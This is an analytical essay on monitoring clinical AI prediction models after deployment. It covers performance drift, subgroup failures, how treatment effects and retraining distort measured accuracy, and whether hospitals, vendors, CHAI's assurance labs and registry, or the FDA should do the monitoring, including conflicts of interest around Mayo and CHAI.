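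Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether errors have become concentrated among particular groups of patients, even if the average has not changed. They also suggest that experts determine the true outcome for the most informative cases first, which makes better use of limited data. They acknowledge that identifying the affected group, and detecting a gradual decline within it, remain open problems.

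If a hospital finds that a model works badly for one group, it still has to decide whether to use the model. In the 2023 Chilcast panel, Halamka gave the hypothetical example of a cardiology model that works well for patients with a body mass index below 31 and poorly for those above 35. He asked whether to discard it or add a "big warning label" restricting it to patients below 31, where its AUC is 0.92. He favoured the label because it may be impossible to build a model that works for everyone.

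Jody Ranck, the moderator, accepted the idea but asked whether some populations would be left without algorithms, and whether they would get the same level of care. Doctors define obesity as a body mass index of 30 or more, so the label in this example would exclude most patients with obesity, who are also at higher risk of heart disease. They would be no worse off than before the model was introduced, but the gap between their care and everyone else's could widen.

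Suchi Saria replied that drug labels already specify which patients a treatment is for. She also suggested using reimbursement to encourage developers to build models for neglected groups. Reimbursement answers Ranck's worry better than a label alone, because a label protects patients from bad predictions without giving anyone a reason to build a model that works for them. Halamka then acknowledged that some people have no data from which to build a model. His staff had looked at 75 countries and found robust digital patient records in only 22.

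A label also needs monitoring. The limit of 31 would come from a past test, and the model might later become unreliable at 28 or improve at 33. The hospital would have to keep running the model silently on the patients the label excludes to find out whether its performance for them had changed.

### When treatment changes the result

A more fundamental problem is that a model's measured accuracy changes when clinicians act on its predictions. Suppose a model flags 150 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate without treatment. Its positive predictive value is 67%. Clinicians respond to the alerts and prevent 40 of the 100 from deteriorating, so only 60 of the 150 do. The measured value falls to 40% because the alerts led to effective treatment, even though the model has not changed.

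The measured value can also improve while patients do worse. If nurses tire of the alerts and begin to ignore them, the value climbs back to 67% while 40 more patients deteriorate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes that better performance after deployment does not prove benefit, and worse performance does not by itself prove harm. It also shows that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. In the example, if 67% of flagged patients still deteriorated, the alerts would have changed nothing.

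*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that false alarms can increase if a hospital tries to avoid this problem by looking only at untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment has not altered. This is because clinicians mostly leave patients untreated when the model rates their risk as low, and their decisions change as they come to trust it more. The paper finds that monitoring can still be valid if the hospital compares patients with similar recorded characteristics, and if treated and untreated patients either do not differ in other relevant ways or differ in ways that stay constant over time. Routine records cannot fully confirm either condition. The paper's simulations also indicate that excessive trust in a model may delay detection of a decline in its performance, presumably because few high-risk patients are left untreated.

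Hiding alerts for a random sample of patients would give a more reliable answer, but it would be hard to justify if the alerts were saving lives.

Statistically valid testing does not solve this problem. Given enough patients, the performance test would confirm the fall from 67% to 40% as a real loss of performance, because it compares measured results without identifying why they differ. Dolin and colleagues leave causal analysis of failures to future work. Their method handles small samples and arbitrary thresholds well, but a hospital still needs to know which patients received treatment because of an alert.

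### Retraining and scheduled updates

Halamka does not explain what he means by "constant fine tuning". It could involve recalibration, which adjusts predicted risks to match observed rates, or retraining, which fits the model again using newer data. Some problems require neither. Faust and colleagues advise looking for faults in the incoming data first and retraining only if a significant loss of performance persists, although they also see value in routine retraining if a team has time.

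Retraining a model on patients it has helped can make it worse. In the example above, only 40% of flagged patients in the new records deteriorated. If the hospital retrains the model on those records without accounting for treatment, the model may estimate such patients' risk at 40% rather than 67%. With an alert threshold of 50%, it would stop flagging them, and they would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

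I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a study in which researchers simulated this kind of effect using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. A new mortality model built after a kidney injury model had been in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the researchers introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

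These losses are simulated, and the wide ranges suggest that the damage depends heavily on circumstances, but they are still a serious objection to constant retraining by default. The researchers recommend simulating the update strategy at each site before using it, and recording how and when predictions influence clinical decisions. Without that record, a hospital cannot easily separate a model's errors from the effects of treatment.

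Updating a model automatically as data arrive brings further risks. If Control Tower had done this when the troponin code changed, it might have learned to associate missing tests with patients' needs, even though the right solution was to fix the code. Dolin and colleagues add that such systems need frequent outcome data, may react to random fluctuations, and make it hard to tell which version produced a given result.

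A safer approach is to prepare for changes that staff know are coming. Davis and colleagues suggest that a team of clinicians and IT specialists track planned software updates and coding revisions and adjust the affected models beforehand. This might have prevented much of the STAT and MIT model's collapse after the 2015 switch of diagnosis codes, since hospitals knew the date in advance. For models that count as medical devices, Rotalinti and colleagues describe plans that developers agree on with the FDA. These cover which changes developers may make, how they will test them and how they will reverse an update that makes performance worse.

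Nigam Shah's idea of updating models on a fixed schedule, which Halamka and Cerrato relayed, can leave long gaps between updates. At the illustrative rate of decline in Shah's sample notice, a model that began with an AUC of 0.76 would fall to about 0.59 by its first scheduled retraining. The Stanford framework, which Shah co-wrote, schedules reviews of each model's results and specifies what staff should do if those results change.

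## Who should monitor: health systems, vendors and outside bodies

Stanford Health Care has the data scientists to carry out the plan that Keyes and colleagues describe. A small hospital that buys its models may have none, so the vendor, an independent testing body, a regulator or a larger hospital would have to do part of the work. Halamka has discussed all of these, but in separate columns and interviews, and he is much clearer about who should approve a model than about who should monitor it afterwards.

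### Health systems

Halamka gives most of the responsibility to the organisation that uses the model. In 2021 he and Cerrato asked clinicians and IT leaders to watch for changes in practice. In 2026 he told KFF that Mayo requires a data card, a model card and a risk rank before a predictive model goes live. The data card describes the patients in the training data, including their genetics and environmental exposures. The model card shows the model's performance by race, ethnicity, zip code, age and gender. Mayo then "qualifies" the model by giving it one of the six risk ranks.

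Mayo's turnaround of a week or two is fast. According to CHAI's *Case Study* (2026), fifteen health systems that CHAI brought together reported spending two weeks to two months on a single product, much of it chasing vendors for missing documents.

In their column on oversight, Halamka and Cerrato write that Mayo's executive-led process has reviewed more than 100 clinical applications this year. Reviewers consider the complexity of the AI, the clinical setting, performance and safety, user training, workflow, privacy, security and life-cycle management. For complex tools that could affect urgent or critical decisions, Mayo requires a qualified clinician to review the output and make the decision.

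This rule gives some protection against a model that has drifted. The column describes a Nevada nurse who refused to give intravenous fluids to a dialysis patient after a sepsis alert, and a doctor then chose a different treatment. But the rule doesn't help when a model fails to raise an alert, because the clinician has nothing to overrule.

Mayo has put its chief AI implementation officer, Micky Tripathi, in charge of algorithms after approval, although Halamka's columns do not explain how Mayo does this work. The Conference Board's profile *Micky Tripathi* lists "ongoing monitoring" across Mayo as part of his job. When Halamka described the post to KFF, he mentioned rapid deployment and safety but not monitoring.

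Other hospitals seem to have the same gap. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that almost every health system now has a committee and a validation study for new tools, but far fewer can say who checks for drift 18 months later.

### Vendors

In *AI for Sale*, Cerrato and Halamka tell hospitals to distrust vendors' claims, such as promises to automate all their billing or to fit into the hospital's network with almost no effort. They want evidence that a product is accurate, measurably benefits patients and is fair to groups that large data sets have overlooked.

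They do not accept FDA clearance as a substitute. They cite an analysis of more than 900 AI devices, which found that manufacturers reported clinical performance studies at the time of approval for only about half of the devices and acknowledged that there had been none for a quarter. Of the devices with such studies, 2% had a randomised trial. Many devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one and may not have to test it on patients.

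All these demands apply before purchase. Halamka says little about vendors' duties after the sale, but his examples suggest some that he does not propose himself. A vendor's software update once broke a Mayo algorithm, so vendors should presumably warn customers before changing anything a model depends on. They should also record which version produced each score, because otherwise a hospital cannot easily tell a faulty update from a change in its patients.

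Others have been more direct. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to set up monitoring. In October 2026, the chief medical information officers of Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians discussed vendors' accountability after installation (Dyrda, 2026, *‘AI is a living organism’*). A few weeks later, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that the American Medical Association had assigned separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations.

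The 15 health systems in CHAI's exercise asked vendors how they monitor a model after deployment and what happens if its performance changes. Cerrato and Halamka's advice to buyers includes neither question. Both would be worth settling in the contract, while the hospital still has some bargaining power.

Vendors could not do all the monitoring even if they agreed to. A vendor can see when its own update causes a fault at every customer, but it often will not know which patients at a particular hospital later developed sepsis. It also has a commercial reason to play down a decline in its algorithm's performance.

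### Assurance labs and CHAI's registry

The most ambitious plan Halamka has backed would have given part of the monitoring to assurance labs, independent bodies that test health AI models against shared standards and report the results. Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues proposed a public-private network of these labs in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), which appeared online in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, in December 2023. They argued that the United States had no public, nationwide way to evaluate models objectively and keep assessing the consequences of their use.

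According to the summary in Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance*, the labs would test models from vendors and hospitals, help developers fix problems such as bias, and contribute to a public national registry. They could also monitor models in use to check that the models were meeting their objectives. This is the clearest statement under Halamka's name that a body outside the hospital should share in monitoring.

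Shah and colleagues also considered local labs, government-run labs, commercial labs and helping developers to test their products locally. They suggested starting with a few labs that tried different approaches. In their January 2024 column, Halamka and Cerrato argued against two of the alternatives because small hospitals would be at a disadvantage if every provider had to build its own lab, and labs run by large AI developers would raise ethical problems. They acknowledged that a national network could approve unsuitable algorithms if it ignored local workflows, but did not explain how an outside lab would get the local data it needed to avoid this.

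CHAI tried to build the network. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, envisaged about 30 labs and told reporters that two would be running by the end of 2024. That October, about 80 people from member organisations were still asking who would pay for validation and how poorer hospitals would get access to the results. In December, Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, and his co-author Keith Woeltje compared the plan's feasibility to that of building a sandcastle in a hurricane, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*.

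The plan collapsed in early 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Anderson recalled that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. He later called the labs a misstep. CHAI had assumed clinicians most wanted tests before purchase, but "it was the post-deployment monitoring" that interested them. His account supports Halamka's view that testing before purchase is not enough, and suggests that monitoring is expensive even for a rich hospital.

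CHAI certified a smaller testing service in May 2025. The software company BeeKeeperAI let vendors test heart failure models on patient data from two medical schools, Mount Sinai's in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* explains that developers would pay for the tests and decide whether to publish the results, so a vendor could withhold a bad one. The service offered external validation but could not validate a model on a particular hospital's patients, which is the test that Halamka's examples of Minnesota and rural Georgia call for.

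CHAI's planned registry came closer to monitoring. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*, Anderson said in 2025 that hospitals would use common measures to report how each model performed locally. Eleven health systems, including Cleveland Clinic, Kaiser Permanente and Stanford but not Mayo, were to help choose the measures. A hospital whose sepsis model had started to miss cases could have checked whether others had the same problem. If so, the vendor's latest update would be a likely cause; otherwise, the hospital could start by checking its own data.

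As of late 2026, the registry is narrower than the one planned in 2025. CHAI launched a trial version with founding partners in late 2025, according to its *Building Trust, Together* (2026). In August 2026 CHAI described the registry as a public repository where developers publish model cards, and said that it does not certify products. It also listed continuous monitoring among the topics hospitals need to discuss beyond what the cards contain. CHAI's *Applied Model Card*, the registry's page about the format, describes what vendors submit and does not mention results from hospitals. Neither description suggests that the plan to share monitoring results has been carried out.

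CHAI has instead directed hospitals towards companies that sell software for managing AI. A presentation by Lucy Orr-Ewing, its director of strategy and policy, lists monitoring and local validation among the services these companies offer. This does not solve the problem for hospitals that cannot afford them. In *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, a December 2026 interview with Hughes (2026), Anderson still described proof that the tools work as the industry's biggest obstacle.

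### Regulators

Halamka told KFF that rigorous testing before a product reaches the market was unlikely because the FDA had promised "a bit of a light touch". He said it would probably be up to "the marketplace, the innovators and provider organizations" to decide what to use and how. He did not say whether he approved of this.

The prediction fits poorly with Halamka's comparison to drugs, because a regulator can restrict a drug or remove it from sale. He does not say who would fill the regulator's role for algorithms.

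The FDA may be limited more by capacity than by law. According to Fierce Healthcare's report on the registry, the agency cannot assess how models perform in practice after authorising them. At a *Politico* event in 2025, the Democratic congressman Ami Bera and Kev Coleman of the Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank, both said the agency had the legal authority to regulate AI. Coleman said it had to adapt to the market, as it had before. Thomas Keane, the federal health IT chief, believes the Trump administration can work out how to monitor deployed AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*.

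Many models would go unmonitored even if the FDA had more staff. Shah and colleagues point out that some models for detecting disease early, as well as those for scheduling and billing, fall outside regulation. They wanted developers and hospitals to test and monitor these models as rigorously as regulated ones.

### Whether hospitals can do the work

With the labs gone and the FDA holding back, hospitals are left to do most of the monitoring, and many do not test their models at the start. Cerrato and Halamka cite a survey of more than 2,400 hospitals in which over a third said they had not evaluated accuracy locally. Without that evaluation, a hospital has no baseline for measuring a later decline.

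Cerrato and Halamka also write in the column that 56% of the hospitals evaluated their models for bias, but this figure may be reversed. They cite it as evidence of poor vetting, in a sentence that begins with "But", which would make more sense if 56% had not evaluated their models for bias and only 44% had.

Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, was more pessimistic. He said in 2024 that an AI tool needs validation in the setting where clinicians use it, and that he knew of no US health system capable of doing this, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*. Taken literally, this is too strong, since Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres in the Midwest, told Axios that its analysts validate every new AI product before deployment. But its chief medical officer for virtual care added that the work takes a lot of resources, still relies on outside studies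 and is hardly sustainable for smaller systems.

The staff time needed for monitoring depends heavily on what a hospital checks. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Got cash for the AI babysitter?*, Stanford's audit of two models took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. At that rate, auditing 100 models once a year would take about 5,750 hours, or roughly three full-time staff. The routine checks of Mayo's palliative care model added up to only 9 to 17 hours a year, but they did not cover the accuracy of its predictions.

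Mayo's chief AI officer said in August 2026 that maintenance costs for clinical AI were "far higher" than expected (Diaz, 2026, *Mayo AI chief*). In a Scientific American article, Nigam Shah of Stanford asked whether AI would be viable if it improved care but made it more expensive, by a hypothetical 20%. His question also applies to Halamka's demand for surveillance of "every use".

Halamka says organisations that can develop and test AI have a "societal responsibility" to help those that cannot, such as smaller hospitals. Mayo has about 50 affiliates around the world, typically community hospitals, and some have asked it which AI to deploy. Mayo examines products and recommends those it considers good enough. Halamka told KFF that Mayo looks at a product's positive predictive value, its risk and its "post market surveillance".

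This would spare a small hospital much of the work of choosing. It might also reduce inequality between health systems. Rural and under-resourced systems may have the most to gain from AI but are the least able to obtain and deploy it, according to a *NEJM AI* article by Hwang and colleagues, summarised in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026).

However, qualifying a product at Mayo is not the same as monitoring it locally. A positive predictive value that Mayo accepts may not hold at an affiliate, just as Mayo's palliative care model did not carry over to its wider health system. Halamka mentions post-market surveillance but does not say whether Mayo would measure the product at each affiliate or only look at results from elsewhere.

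Even with Mayo's help, a small hospital would have too few patients for some kinds of monitoring. Confirming that the sepsis detection rate had fallen from 50% to 30% would require about 90 sepsis cases for each period. A hospital with two cases a month would need almost four years to collect that many for one period. Pooling results from similar affiliates would be quicker but could hide a fault at one of them.

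With access to the data, Mayo could check each affiliate's inputs and alert counts remotely. These checks would catch many of the faults that Mayo found in its own systems. Affiliates could then limit outcome reviews, which are slower, to models in the highest risk ranks, such as the one that injects insulin. Halamka has described both the risk ranks and the hospital network this would need, but he has not connected them in this way.

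### Conflicts of interest

It is unclear whether Mayo could judge products impartially in this role. Mayo Clinic Platform helps developers test and deploy models, and the products it qualifies for affiliates include some "built by Mayo". Halamka told KFF that Mayo's chief executive had asked him to reach 4 billion people with qualified algorithms by 2030, a target that gives him an incentive to spread algorithms rather than withdraw them.

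Critics raised a similar objection to CHAI, which Halamka chairs. Mayo was among the founding health systems that pledged $1.25 million to it, according to Fierce Healthcare's investigation of the labs. The venture capital firm a16z argued that representatives of Google, Microsoft and Mayo led CHAI, and that large companies would control which AI products reached the market. Academic medical centres might have hosted the labs, so a start-up might have had to show its model to an institution that was building a competing one.

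In June 2024, Republican members of Congress warned the FDA against handing its responsibilities to organisations that did not guarantee small businesses a voice. That December, some members asked the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to back away from assurance labs, according to a news item that Mediformatica listed. The Trump administration went further in October 2025, when HHS deputy secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary, in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, rejected any role for CHAI as an "implicitly government-backed regulator" and refused to make taxpayers fund the labs. According to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*, O'Neill also said that nobody should feel compelled to submit work to competitors or people entangled with them.

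Anderson replied that CHAI was neither a regulator nor a gatekeeper, and that people had mistaken its interest in transparency for an attempt to become one. He had earlier said that labs should have no commercial ties to the vendors whose models they tested. CHAI's certification rules also required testing services to disclose conflicts of interest.

These answers address compulsion better than conflicts of interest. CHAI had no legal power to make anyone use a lab, although a start-up might have felt obliged to if hospitals came to expect it. Disclosing a conflict to a hospital does not remove it. Mount Sinai, for example, had invested in BeeKeeperAI, the company that ran tests on its data. The investment did not breach Anderson's standard, which concerned ties to the vendor being tested, but it gave Mount Sinai a financial interest in selling more tests.

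Halamka argues that, for ethical reasons, large AI developers should not run labs. The same objection applies, though less strongly, to Mayo, which builds models and helps sell other companies' models. He could answer that Mayo also treats patients and would suffer if it used bad models. That is a good reason to trust Mayo's choices for its own wards, but a weaker reason to trust them for a rural affiliate whose patients differ from Mayo's.

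Local monitoring is a partial safeguard, because a hospital with its own results can challenge an approval from Mayo, a vendor or a lab. To do so, the hospital needs access to the underlying data and the freedom to publish its findings, even if Mayo runs the software.
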